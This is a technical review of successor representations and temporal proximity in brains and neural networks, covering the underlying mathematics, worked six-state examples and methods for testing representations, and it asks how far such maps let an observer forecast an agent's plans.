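# Temporal proximity in learned representations and the prediction of agents' plans

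## States, representations and plans: the terms of the question

An agent, whether an animal or a computer program, has some pattern of internal activity for each situation it meets. Learning shapes these patterns, and it may make the patterns for two situations similar when one situation tends to follow soon after the other. According to a leading theory, the hippocampus, a brain structure that mammals need for memory and navigation, arranges its activity this way, and researchers have looked for the same arrangement in artificial neural networks. Such an arrangement would carry information about the future, so an observer who could read it might be able to predict what the agent will do some time before it acts.

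In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) put a simulated agent in a four-room building, laid out as a grid of cells with one-cell hallways joining the rooms. At each step the agent tries to move up, down, left or right. It moves as intended two times in three and otherwise slips in one of the other directions. If it runs into a wall, it stays where it was. Suppose the agent is in the upper-left room, and an observer with a complete recording of its internal activity has to predict where it will be in fifty steps.

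The recording might reveal only the agent's current cell, which a ceiling camera could also show. It might reveal which cells usually come next from here, averaged over all the agent's trips. Or it might reveal which hallway the agent is heading for on this trip, and perhaps its intended destination two rooms away. Because the agent slips, even that would not determine its exact cell at step fifty, but it would greatly reduce the possibilities. People could describe any of these as reading the future out of the agent, but they support very different predictions.

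A *state* is one situation the agent can be in, such as a cell on the floor plan of a building or a position in a puzzle. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In the building, the policy and the layout together determine the probability of each next state. A *representation* is the pattern of activity, in neurons or network units, that goes with a state. *Temporal proximity* is how soon and how often one state tends to follow another. It often matches proximity in space, but two cells on either side of a wall may be dozens of steps apart on foot even though they are adjacent on the floor plan.

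### From cognitive maps to predictive maps

In the 1940s, the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that animals form a mental map of their surroundings, which he called a cognitive map. Most of his contemporaries explained a rat's progress through a maze as a chain of learned responses to stimuli. Momennejad (2024), in *Memory and Planning in Brains and Machines*, traces Tolman's idea to his work on latent learning, in which rats learned the layout of a maze without being rewarded for it.

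Tolman's most famous demonstration has not replicated well. In the Sunburst maze of 1946, rats first learned a winding route to food. The experimenters then blocked that route and opened a fan of new paths, and 19 of 53 rats settled on the path that led almost straight to where the food had been. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, gathered 47 experiments with mazes of this kind, including the original, and found that the subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. Often they preferred a path next to the old one or had no preference. The case for cognitive maps does not depend on this one maze, but these results are a reason to be careful about inferring a map from a route. An observer of the four rooms would like to make the reverse inference, from a map to a route.

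*The hippocampus as a spatial map* (O'Keefe and Dostrovsky, 1971) reports recordings from 76 units in and around the hippocampus of 23 rats. Eight units fired only, or most strongly, when the rat was in a particular part of a platform and facing a particular way. Neuroscientists now call such neurons place cells. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky also suggested that activity for one position, together with a signal that the animal was moving, would tend to activate the cells for the positions that come next, so the map would "anticipate" what the animal was about to sense. Despite this suggestion, the paper is known as the start of a purely spatial theory.

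The mathematics came from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that what an agent learns about one state should carry over to another to the degree that the two have similar successors, and that their representations should be similar to the same degree. He called the result the *successor representation*, or SR. It is a table with a row and a column for every state. The entry in row s and column s′ is the number of visits the agent can expect to make to s′ if it starts from s and follows its policy, with later visits counting for less:

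M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ],  t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here sₜ is the state after t steps, and 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if that state is s′ and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the agent's possible futures. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast later visits lose weight.

The answer to the fifty-step question depends heavily on γ. Sutton and colleagues discounted rewards in their four rooms with γ = 0.9. In an SR with that value, a visit ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of a visit now, and a visit fifty steps away for about 0.005. Even if a brain or network stored this table perfectly, an observer could learn almost nothing about step fifty from any one entry. With γ = 0.99, a visit fifty steps away counts for about 0.6.

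The SR depends on the agent's policy as much as on the horizon. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) computes the SR of a small maze for two agents, one that moves at random and one that takes the best route to a goal. The count starts at the next state, so it excludes the agent's present visit. For one square on the shortest path, the entry is 0.16 under the random policy and 0.66 under the best one. Under the best policy, the entries for squares off the path drop to zero. The *random-walk SR* therefore describes the environment, while the *on-policy SR*, computed for the policy the agent actually follows, also describes the agent's habits. A study that finds "the SR" in an agent has to specify which of the two it means.

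Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, combine the two histories. They propose that each place cell stands for one state and fires in proportion to the discounted number of visits the animal can expect to make to that state from its current one. The activity of the whole population is then one row of the table. If a rat always runs a track in the same direction, the cell for a given spot should begin to fire before the rat gets there. The mathematics does not require states to be places, so the proposal extends to sequences of pictures or any other task with states and transitions. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* extends it from the hippocampus proper to the subiculum, which carries most of the hippocampus's output. In that model, subicular cells predict over longer horizons.

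### Why a map is not a route

Edwin Guthrie's objection to Tolman applies to all of this. He complained that Tolman's theory covered what the rat knew and neglected what it would do, so that the rat was "left buried in thought". *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, agreed with Tolman that maps exist but accepted Guthrie's objection. Tolman thought it obvious that a hungry rat with the food box on its map would go there and eat. Miller, Galanter and Pribram replied that something still had to turn the rat's knowledge into action, and that no one had explained what.

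An experiment by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt at the University of Iowa shows that knowing a rat's map of a maze is not enough to predict which way it will turn. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The experimenters then made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first trial, the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the reverse. All the rats had received the same training and presumably had much the same map. Someone who knew that map perfectly, but not which rats would be made hungry and which thirsty, could have predicted their turns no better than by guessing.

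The SR has the same gap. To calculate a state's value, the agent multiplies each entry in that state's row of M by the reward available in the corresponding state and adds up the products: V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′). The scheme is attractive because the rewards R are separate from M, so an agent whose food has moved can work out new values at once without relearning the building. But an observer who has only M is missing the rewards, which change from one trip to the next.

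A random-walk SR reflects the layout of an environment but does not show where any agent is going. An on-policy SR also reflects how often the agent takes each route. These frequencies help with prediction, since if an agent turns left at a junction nine times in ten, predicting left will be right nine times in ten. But they describe the agent's usual behavior, and an observer could collect them by watching it, without examining its internal state. If the agent in the four rooms leaves the upper-left room by the east hallway on half its trips and by the south hallway on the other half, its SR row for that room will give weight to both sides of the building on every trip, even when the agent has already chosen one.

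This follows from what the table stores. Stachenfeld and colleagues point out that the SR averages over all the sequences of actions the agent might take, which makes it quicker to use but less flexible than simulating particular futures step by step. Carvalho and colleagues make the same distinction between a predictive model, which an agent can run forward to answer almost any question about the future given enough time, and a predictive representation, which stores answers to only certain questions. The SR gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state, but not where the agent will be at step fifty of a particular trip. A single entry cannot even distinguish a likely visit in the distant future from an unlikely visit soon, because both can produce the same middling value.

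### Options, subgoals and plans

Agents rarely need to plan fifty separate moves in advance. Momennejad gives the example of a trip overseas, which one can plan down to the choice of socks or as a few large steps, such as buying the ticket and booking the hotel. Treating a sequence of steps as one unit is called *temporal abstraction*. It matters for forecasting because an observer who learns that the agent is heading to the east hallway learns something about many moves at once.

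The standard formal version is the *option*, introduced by Sutton and colleagues. An option has three parts: a set of states where the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a rule giving the probability of stopping in each state. In the four rooms, they wrote eight options by hand, one for each of the two hallways in each room. The agent may start an option anywhere in the room or in the hallway that isn't the target. The policy takes the agent along a shortest path to the target hallway while keeping a low risk of entering the other one by accident, and the option stops as soon as the agent is outside the room. A *subgoal* is the state where one option is meant to end and the next to begin.

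Options made planning much faster in this building. Sutton and colleagues computed the value of every cell for reaching a goal in one of the hallways. With single moves, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round, and after two rounds most of the building still had none. With the hallway options, values reached every cell in two rounds. They acknowledged that the example favored the method because the goal lay exactly where some of the options end. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, hallway options alone could not reach it, and the program needed single moves as well.

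They also remark in passing that once an agent uses options, its current state no longer determines what it will do next, even on average. For an observer, this is probably more important than the speed. In their example, an option for picking up an object and another for putting it down may call for different actions in the same intermediate state. Likewise, an agent in the middle of the upper-left room will step right or down depending on which hallway option it is following. The agent must hold that information somewhere, but a representation of the current cell alone will omit it, however well it captures temporal proximity.

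That extra information is the beginning of a plan. In this report, a *plan* is a sequence of future actions or states that an agent holds internally and that influences what it does. Plans can be very coarse. *Images and Plans* describes them as "rough, sketchy, flexible anticipations", like deciding while brushing one's teeth to answer the letters after lunch. "East hallway, then the far room" would also count, although it leaves most of the individual moves open. An agent can also act without a plan. A program that repeatedly looks up and makes the best move for its current cell may walk straight to the food every time without holding any sequence of future actions or states.

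Learned representations are connected to plans through subgoals. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) argues that the SR is a natural basis for discovering options, and Stachenfeld and colleagues showed that subgoals derived from it tend to fall near doorways and decision points. A good representation may therefore help identify a few places where the agent is likely to stop and choose again. Predicting which of these places the agent will choose on a given occasion requires further information.

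### Present, used, predictive

A *forecast* is an observer's prediction of the agent's future actions or states. People discussing whether internal maps make forecasts possible tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the structure is present, meaning that states close in time have similar representations, or that a *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity out of the activity, can recover temporal proximity from the representations. The second is that the agent uses the structure to choose its actions. The third is that an observer can use the structure to forecast the agent's behaviour.

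None of these guarantees the others. If one layer of the program in the four rooms contains a perfect SR, and the part of the network that selects moves gets no input from that layer, the structure is present but the agent does not use it. If the two are connected, so that the program multiplies its SR by the rewards and moves toward the best result, the agent depends on the SR for every move, but an observer who can see the SR and not the rewards still cannot tell which hallway it will take. A single unit might also happen to be active on trips that end in the lower-right room while the program steers by other units. An observer could then predict very well when a trip will end there, using a signal that plays no part in the behaviour.

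Each claim therefore needs its own kind of evidence. Comparing representations with a calculated SR can show that the structure is present, provided the researcher rules out other explanations, such as a code for position, which would also give nearby cells in an open room similar representations. Showing that the agent uses the structure requires an *intervention*, in which the researcher changes the representation and checks that behaviour shifts in the direction the theory predicts. A forecasting claim needs predictions about moves the agent has not yet made, and a *baseline*, the accuracy a forecaster reaches without reading the agent's internal activity. In the four rooms that baseline could be quite high, because anyone with a floor plan, a record of past trips and a view of the last few moves can often guess the next hallway. Reading the agent's activity helps only to the extent that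 it improves on that guess.

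## What a map built on temporal proximity looks like

Six states are enough to show most of what a successor representation contains. States A, B and C form one triangle and D, E and F form another, with every state one step from the other two in its triangle. A single link joins C to D. The triangles represent two small rooms, and C and D are the two sides of the doorway between them. A walker starts at A and at each step moves to a neighboring state, with each neighbor equally likely. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

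### From single steps to the whole table

Let P be the table of one-step probabilities, so that P(s, u) is the probability that a walker in state s will be in state u one step later. In this building, the row for A has ½ under B and ½ under C, and the row for C has ⅓ under each of A, B and D. These probabilities determine the SR, because expected visits obey a recursion. The discounted number of visits to s′ from s is 1 if s already is s′, plus γ times the number to expect from wherever the walker stands one step later:

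M(s, s′) = 1(s = s′) + γ Σᵤ P(s, u) M(u, s′)

For all pairs of states at once, this is M = I + γPM, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting γPM from both sides gives (I − γP)M = I, and therefore

M = (I − γP)⁻¹.

The same matrix equals the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, where Pᵗ holds the probabilities of being in each state after t steps. This sum is the original definition of the SR written out term by term, and it converges because γ is less than 1.

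For the random walker, the entries in the row for A are about 2.60 for A itself, 1.91 for B, 2.46 for C, 1.45 for D and 0.79 each for E and F. They add up to 10 because the walker is always in exactly one state and the weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

An agent can learn M without ever knowing P. After each step from s to s′, it adjusts the row for s toward what the row for s′ implies:

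M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η [ 1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j) ], for every state j

This is temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent corrects an earlier prediction using a slightly later one. The learning rate η sets the size of each correction. Stachenfeld and colleagues set it to 0.1 in most of their simulations and started from the identity matrix, in which each state predicts only itself. If the walker starts from that matrix and steps from A to C, the entry for C in A's row rises from 0 to 0.09. When it then steps from C to D, the entry for D in C's row also rises to 0.09. The next time it goes from A to C, the entry for D in A's row rises to 0.0081, because the update uses C's row. Predictions spread backward along the paths the agent takes, and over many steps they settle near the values above, though this can take a long time with a high discount factor.

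### Hubs, and the same table in a search engine

B and C are both one step from A, and the walker is equally likely to choose either, yet C scores 2.46 and B scores 1.91. C is a hub with three neighbors, while B has two, and in the long run a random walker spends time in each state in proportion to that state's number of neighbors. Part of C's score therefore reflects how often the walker visits C regardless of where it starts.

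Dividing each entry by the number of neighbors of the state it refers to removes this effect. The row for A becomes 1.30, 0.95, 0.82, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.40, and B moves ahead of C. The corrected table is also symmetric. For example, the entry for C starting from A now equals the entry for A starting from C, while in the raw table they are 2.46 and 1.64.

The choice of when to start counting affects the table as much. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, begin at the next step rather than the present one, as Carvalho and colleagues do. The row for A then becomes 1.77, 2.12, 2.74, 1.61, 0.88 and 0.88, so A no longer scores highest in its own row. Both conventions are legitimate, but a researcher who compares a brain or a network with "the SR" has to choose one, as well as a measure of how closely the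 brain or network matches it.

*Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (Millidge, 2025) shows that the calculation behind this table is the same as personalized PageRank, a version of the algorithm that originally powered Google's search engine. PageRank ranks web pages by how often a random surfer who follows links would land on them. In the personalized version, the surfer sometimes jumps back to a chosen starting page instead of following a link. If the surfer continues with probability γ and restarts with probability 1 − γ, the long-run share of time on each page is the starting page's row of M multiplied by 1 − γ. For example, a walker that restarts at A on one step in ten, on average, spends 26 percent of its time in A, 25 percent in C and 8 percent in F.

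Millidge also suggests that the hippocampus computes this quantity for both memory retrieval and navigation. The algebra allows for this but isn't evidence that it happens, and Millidge notes that the SR's role in the hippocampus is still disputed.

A row of M, scaled to add up to 1, gives the probability distribution of the walker's position when it stops, if it has a one-in-ten chance of stopping before each step. The forecast for step fifty alone is the corresponding row of P⁵⁰.

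### How rooms and doorways appear

A program can recover the two rooms from the eigenvectors of P, even though neither P nor M labels them. An eigenvector of P is a list of scores, one for each state. Replacing each score with the average score over the walker's possible next states multiplies every score by the same number, the eigenvalue.

One such list gives every state the same score and has eigenvalue 1, which reveals nothing about the layout. The next has eigenvalue 0.795:

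A = 1, B = 1, C = 0.59, D = −0.59, E = −1, F = −1

We can check this property at A and C. From A the walker goes to B or C, whose scores of 1 and 0.59 average 0.795, which is 0.795 times A's score of 1. From C it goes to A, B or D, whose scores average 0.47, which is 0.795 times C's score of 0.59.

Scores are positive in one room and negative in the other. Among linked states, C and D differ most, by 1.18, while linked states within the same room differ by at most 0.41. A program can therefore find the two rooms and the link between them using only a record of which state followed which. These can serve as units for temporal abstraction, such as "cross to the right room". Algorithms that look for subgoals often start from eigenvectors like this one.

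*Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, by Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, applies the same method to a simulated enclosure with four rooms. This eigenvector divides the enclosure along a wall, at the doorway, and repeating the procedure on each half separates the four rooms.

This eigenvector matters because the difference it describes fades most slowly. If the walker starts at A, its expected score is 1 now and 0.795ᵗ after t steps, so it halves about every three steps. The score is about a tenth after ten steps and about one hundred-thousandth after fifty. For a walker with no destination, knowing the starting room therefore barely helps predict the room at step fifty, even with a perfect copy of M.

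M has the same eigenvectors as P. An eigenvalue λ of P becomes 1/(1 − γλ) in M, so the constant list gets 10, the room list gets 3.52, and the remaining four get less than 0.9 each. Because of that gap, M can be compressed by keeping only the first two eigenvectors. The row for A then becomes 2.13, 2.13, 2.76, 1.53, 0.73 and 0.73, which still shows the rooms but loses the difference between A and B.

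Comparing whole rows also reveals the doorway. If each row is treated as a point in six dimensions, the straight-line distance is 1.20 between the rows for A and C and 2.21 between the rows for C and D, although both pairs of places are one step apart. Stachenfeld and colleagues used this distance as a stand-in for how far apart two places seem. People overestimate distances across a boundary such as a state line, and in the simulation, points on opposite sides of a barrier also moved apart as the barrier became harder to cross.

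### The graph Laplacian and grid cells

Mathematicians split networks this way long before anyone applied the method to the hippocampus. Their usual tool is the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, where W is a table with a 1 for each pair of linked states and D is a diagonal table of each state's number of neighbors. Multiplying L by a list of scores, one per state, shows how much each state's score differs from its neighbors' scores, so eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary smoothly across the network. The normalized version, I − D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2), adjusts for states with many neighbors.

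For a random walker, P = D⁻¹W, which links the SR to the normalized Laplacian. Multiplying each score in an eigenvector of M by the square root of that state's number of neighbors gives an eigenvector of the normalized Laplacian. Its eigenvalue is 1 − λ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of P, so the room list has a Laplacian eigenvalue of 0.205. The most important eigenvectors of M, which have its largest eigenvalues, therefore correspond to the Laplacian eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

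*Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* states that this equivalence holds when the policy is uniformly random, every move is reversible and each action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods for learning at several time scales, explains that the link is useful in practice because an agent can learn the SR incrementally as it moves, and because the SR, unlike the Laplacian, is a prediction. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017) extended the approach to agents that see only raw pixels and start without a list of states.

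Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which is closely connected to the hippocampus. Each fires at many regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. In a large open room, the faster-varying eigenvectors of the SR also form repeating lattices. Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that grid cells encode the SR in this compressed form. The brain could then clean up a noisy, half-learned map by rebuilding it from the slow eigenvectors, much as two of them recovered most of A's row above. This smoothing would not blur the map across walls, because the eigenvectors can have very different values on either side of a wall.

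The resemblance is imperfect. In a rectangular room, the simulated patterns can have different spacings along the two walls, whereas recorded grid cells usually have about the same spacing in every direction. Stachenfeld and colleagues point to simulations in which the spacing evened out when negative firing rates were ruled out and the requirement on how the patterns relate to each other was loosened. de Cothi and Barry (2020), in *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, build their version from neurons that respond to an animal's distance from walls, and also treat grid cells as a compressed form of the result. All these models involve compression, but they differ in what is compressed, so finding grid-like activity does not by itself show that a brain stores an SR.

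### The same building with a different policy

Now suppose there is food at E and the agent has learned to reach it. From A it always goes to C, then D, then E, and stays there. The visit to A has weight 1, the visit to C has weight 0.9, and the visit to D has weight 0.81. From the third step on the agent is always at E, so the entry for E is 0.729 + 0.6561 + … = 7.29. The row for A is now 1, 0, 0.9, 0.81, 7.29 and 0.

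B is still next door to A, but its entry has dropped from 1.91 to 0 because the agent never goes there. The entry for E, which is still three steps away, has risen from joint lowest to highest. The row reflects the agent's habit, which an observer could also have learned by watching a few trips.

The rooms disappear from the eigenvectors too. If B leads to C and F leads to E, then P has one eigenvalue equal to 1 and all the others are 0. The random walker produced the slow difference between left and right by lingering in each room, but this agent walks straight through. The best-known pictures of rooms and doorways come from random walks, so the representations of a well-trained agent may not show doorways in the same way.

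Such a specialized map can give the agent the wrong values when the reward moves, because those values assume the old policy. If the food moves from E to F, the agent calculates a value of 0 for A, because its table has 0 for F in A's row, even though F is only one step from D. The random-walk SR gives A a value of 0.79 times the reward. According to Stachenfeld and colleagues, a new reward should likewise leave place cells unchanged at first. Their firing should shift only as the animal changes its habits and gains experience of the new routes.

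Records of several agents raise a further problem. Suppose one agent shuttles between A and C, and another goes back and forth between C and E by way of D. No agent in the recording has gone from A to E. The temporal-difference rule still gives A's row a positive entry for E, because it updates A's row using C's row, which also reflects the second agent's trips. Methods that learn from pairs of states on the same trip leave the entry at zero. Lawson and colleagues describe the first result as the SR of a blended policy and the second as a blend of separate SRs. The SR of a blended policy helps an agent that must combine pieces of old trips to reach a new goal, but it can mislead an observer because none of the recorded agents follows that policy.

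### Changing the horizon

The table below gives the row for A under both policies at three discount factors.

| Policy | γ | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Random walk | 0.9 | 2.60 | 1.91 | 2.46 | 1.45 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Random walk | 0.99 | 15.68 | 15.01 | 21.96 | 20.53 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| A, C, D, E, stay | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
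| A, C, D, E, stay | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 7.29 | 0 |
| A, C, D, E, stay | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 97.03 | 0 |

Only 5 percent of the total in the random walker's row is on the far side of the doorway at γ = 0.5. That share rises to 30 percent at 0.9 and 47 percent at 0.99. By then the row mostly reflects how many neighbors each state has, and the rows for all six states look much alike, so the map is less informative about where the walker started. For the agent with a fixed route, a longer horizon puts more weight on the destination.

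Under either policy, changing γ changes the eigenvectors' relative weight in M but not the eigenvectors themselves. A higher γ gives more weight to the slow ones. The division into rooms is therefore the same at every horizon, though easier to see at some than at others. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus might hold maps with several horizons side by side, since place cells nearer one end of it respond to larger areas.

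### Direction, distance and similarity

The fixed route also shows that an SR has a direction. The entry for E starting from A is 7.29, while the entry for A starting from E is 0. In *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, Keck, Barry and colleagues (2025) study a learning rule that ignores order and responds only to two states occurring close together in time. Such a rule learns the SR of an imaginary agent whose steps average the real agent's forward steps and the same steps run backward.

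For an agent that always moves clockwise around a ring of six stops, with γ = 0.9, the directed SR gives the next stop a value of 1.92 and the stop the agent just left a value of 1.26. The symmetric version gives both 1.77, and its table would be the same for an agent that always moves counterclockwise. The symmetric map keeps the shape of the ring but discards the direction of travel, which a forecaster would want. However, in simulations by Keck and colleagues, agents with symmetric maps did better at reaching new targets where every path ran both ways. Agents with directed maps did better where paths ran only one way.

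It is tempting to treat either kind of map as a table of distances, but raw SR entries don't behave like distances. The random walker's entry for A from A is 2.60 and its entry for C from C is 3.01, whereas every state should be equally close to itself. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, correct this by comparing each entry with the target's entry for itself:

d(s, g) = log [ M(g, g) / M(s, g) ]

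This works because a walker has to reach g once before it can visit it again. If H is the number of steps until that first arrival, then M(s, g) equals the average of γᴴ, multiplied by M(g, g). Therefore d is −log E[γᴴ], as *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) proves for any fixed policy. Myers and colleagues prove that such distances obey the triangle inequality even when actions have uncertain outcomes, so the distance from one state to another is never more than the total by way of a third.

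Dividing d by −log γ converts it into a number of steps. For the random walker, the distance is 1.9 steps from A to C, 2.9 from A to B, and 4.4 from C to A, although the shortest path is one step in all three cases. The distance depends on direction, even though every link runs both ways, because a random walker reaches the hub sooner than it reaches a particular corner. For the agent with the fixed route, the distance from A is exactly three steps to E and infinite to B.

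Myers and colleagues also define a version that uses, for each pair of states, the policy that gets from one to the other fastest. If each action has only one possible outcome, this version is the length of the shortest path. It depends on what an agent could do in the building, not on what it tends to do. Researchers can use this difference to tell the theories apart, because a map based on shortest paths and an SR both bend around walls, but only the SR reflects a preferred direction of travel.

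Temporal proximity also differs from having an equivalent future. Suppose there is a reward of 1 in both C and D. Bisimulation groups states that offer the same reward and have the same chances of leading into each group. For the random walker, it would group A, B, E and F together, since each is a corner next to one other corner and one doorway. The SR places A and E about as far apart as any two states in the building. A network trained only to predict the random walker's future reward could give A and E identical representations without error. Such a network would have learned a good deal about the future that a test for temporal proximity would miss.

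## How to test a representation for temporal proximity

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an animal or network that knows the six-state building well has activity for states A to F that is arranged like an SR. The usual procedure is to record the activity for each state, compute how similar each pair of patterns is, compare these similarities with those an SR would produce, and then rule out rival explanations. Success would show only that the structure is present, not that the animal or network uses it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls structure "inert" if a probe can find it but it plays no causal role in the model's response.

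### From states to a table of similarities

The choice of states determines which theories the test can tell apart. In *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017) randomly assigned 12 pictures of objects to the nodes of a graph for each of 23 volunteers. On the first day, the volunteers saw the objects in the order of a random walk on the graph. On the second day, they saw seven of the objects in random order while in a scanner, with each of the 42 possible transitions occurring ten times per block. Dropping five objects allowed more repeats of each transition but left fewer pairs to compare.

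Researchers usually average over visits to get one pattern per state. In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave a language model random walks over a grid of words and averaged the model's activity for each word over its occurrences among the last 50 words. Averaging reduces noise, but it also removes differences between visits to C, such as whether the agent came from A or from D.

Call the pattern for state i hᵢ, a list with one number per neuron, network unit or small block of brain tissue. Two common measures for a pair of states are

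distance: D(i, j) = ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

cosine similarity: S(i, j) = hᵢ · hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, compares such a table with another table for the same states. The second table can come from a theory, a network or another brain. As *Representational geometry* points out, RSA doesn't require matching neurons to network units, because it never compares the patterns themselves.

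Noise inflates distances, since two noisy measurements of the same pattern never match exactly. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, describe cross-validated distances as a remedy. One version computes the difference between two patterns separately in two independent sets of measurements, multiplies the two differences entry by entry, and sums the products. When the true patterns are identical, this sum averages zero, so it is sometimes negative.

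### Comparing the table with the prediction

For the random walker with γ = 0.9, the SR corrected for hubs is 0.95 for A–B and E–F, 0.82 for the other four links inside the rooms, and 0.59 for C–D. It is 0.48 for pairs two steps apart and 0.40 for pairs three steps apart.

The simplest comparison is a correlation across all pairs. Lepori and colleagues use one they call distance correlation (statisticians use that name for a different quantity):

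DC = Corr( ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖, d(i, j) )

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the states themselves, which on their grids is the number of steps. A high value shows that states far apart in the world have patterns far apart in the network, but not why. Across the 15 pairs in the six-state building, the corrected SR and the number of steps correlate at −0.89. A brain that stored only shortest paths would therefore match the SR closely, and a researcher who tested only for the SR would probably report finding it.

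The two theories predict different similarities for the seven linked pairs. A–B, A–C and C–D are all one step apart, so a shortest-path map gives them equal similarity. In the SR, A–B is more similar than A–C, and C–D is much less similar than either. Ranking the three pairs by the distance between whole rows of M gives the same order.

The scoring method should reward a theory for getting such details right. *Representational models* recommends Kendall's τₐ for ranked data when any of the theories predicts ties, as shortest-path distance does. This measure adds one for each pair of entries in the table that theory and data rank the same way, subtracts one for each pair they rank in opposite ways, and divides the total by the number of pairs. Ties add zero. If the data matched the corrected SR exactly, the SR would score 0.82 and the number of steps 0.69.

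Formulas called "SR" can make different predictions. Garvert and colleagues computed theirs as (I − γW)⁻¹, using the table of links W instead of the transition probabilities P. This formula counts paths, and many paths go through hubs. For the six states, with γ at 85 percent of the largest value that keeps the sum finite, it gives 1.11 for A–B, 1.30 for A–C and 1.37 for C–D, the reverse of the order above. A researcher therefore has to choose the formula before looking at the data.

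Leaving γ free makes it easier for the theory to fit noise. Schütt and colleagues fit such parameters on some states and subjects and test the result on others, which requires at least six states. Six states are also very few for judging significance. The 15 pairs of states are not independent, because each state appears in five of them, so the usual check is to shuffle the state labels and repeat the comparison. The building is so symmetrical that its 720 possible labelings produce only 90 different tables, so even a perfect match cannot have a p-value below 1/90, or about 0.011.

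RSA can also miss structure in a representation, so a poor match to the SR is weaker evidence than it appears. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, model four neurons that together encode a direction on a ring. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle loses no information, yet it can change the similarity between perpendicular directions from 0 to as much as 0.5. Opposite directions always have a similarity of 0, so at some rotations perpendicular directions look as unrelated as opposite ones, despite being closer on the ring. A feature that causes large changes in activity can also hide one that matters more to the computation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), networks that computed equally complex features looked less like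 one another than like a network that computed only simple ones. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) concludes that RSA reliably reflects what a linear network computes only if constraints on the network's representation allow a single similarity table.

### Dirichlet energy

A simpler measure asks only whether linked states have similar patterns. The Dirichlet energy of a representation is

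E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,  summed over linked pairs i, j

Computing the energy requires the graph but no policy or discount factor, so the energy alone cannot distinguish an SR from a shortest-path map. A low energy can also be misleading. It is zero if every state has the same pattern, although such a representation is not a map, and it falls when the patterns shrink, even if the map's shape stays the same. For example, halving every score in the list that separates the two rooms reduces its energy from 2.07 to 0.52.

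Lepori and colleagues corrected for scale by dividing by the same sum over all pairs, linked or not. Unrelated random patterns then score about 0.47 in the six-state building, because 7 of the 15 pairs are linked, and the room list scores 0.07. But a unit that is on in one room and off in the other scores 0.11, even though it contains nothing about the layout inside either room. If the rooms had different wall colors, a network that registered only color would score very well. Park and colleagues instead standardized the activity to rule out a collapse, and got similar but noisier results.

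### Repetition suppression

Brain scanners cannot resolve single neurons. A typical 3-millimeter block of tissue contains more than 100,000, and its average response may be the same for every state. Barron, Garvert and Behrens (2016), in *Repetition suppression*, explain a way around this. Neurons respond less when something they are sensitive to repeats, so if i and j activate overlapping groups of neurons, showing i first should weaken the response to j:

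RS(i → j) = y(j after an unrelated item) − y(j after i)

Here y is the average response to j, and a larger difference means more overlap. This measure, unlike a distance, can differ between i → j and j → i, so it could in principle reveal the direction of an SR.

Its main weakness in this setting is that the brain also responds less to events it expects, and an animal that has learned its way around expects C after A. Garvert and colleagues showed the objects in random order during scanning, so that no object gave any clue to the next, but an expectation learned the day before could persist. Barron and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys in which neurons responded more strongly to sequences that broke the transitions the monkeys had learned. Attention and suppression passed on from an earlier brain region can also affect the measure, as can timing. In one experiment, the visual cortex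 showed suppression when an image repeated after 0.4 seconds but not after 6, while the orbitofrontal cortex showed it at both delays. Finding no suppression therefore doesn't show that two representations are separate.

### Look-alikes and their controls

Several other kinds of structure can give neighboring states similar patterns.

| Look-alike | Example in the six-state building | Control |
|---|---|---|
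| Similar appearance | A, B and C have the same wall color | Assign appearances at random, or include visual similarity as a competing predictor |
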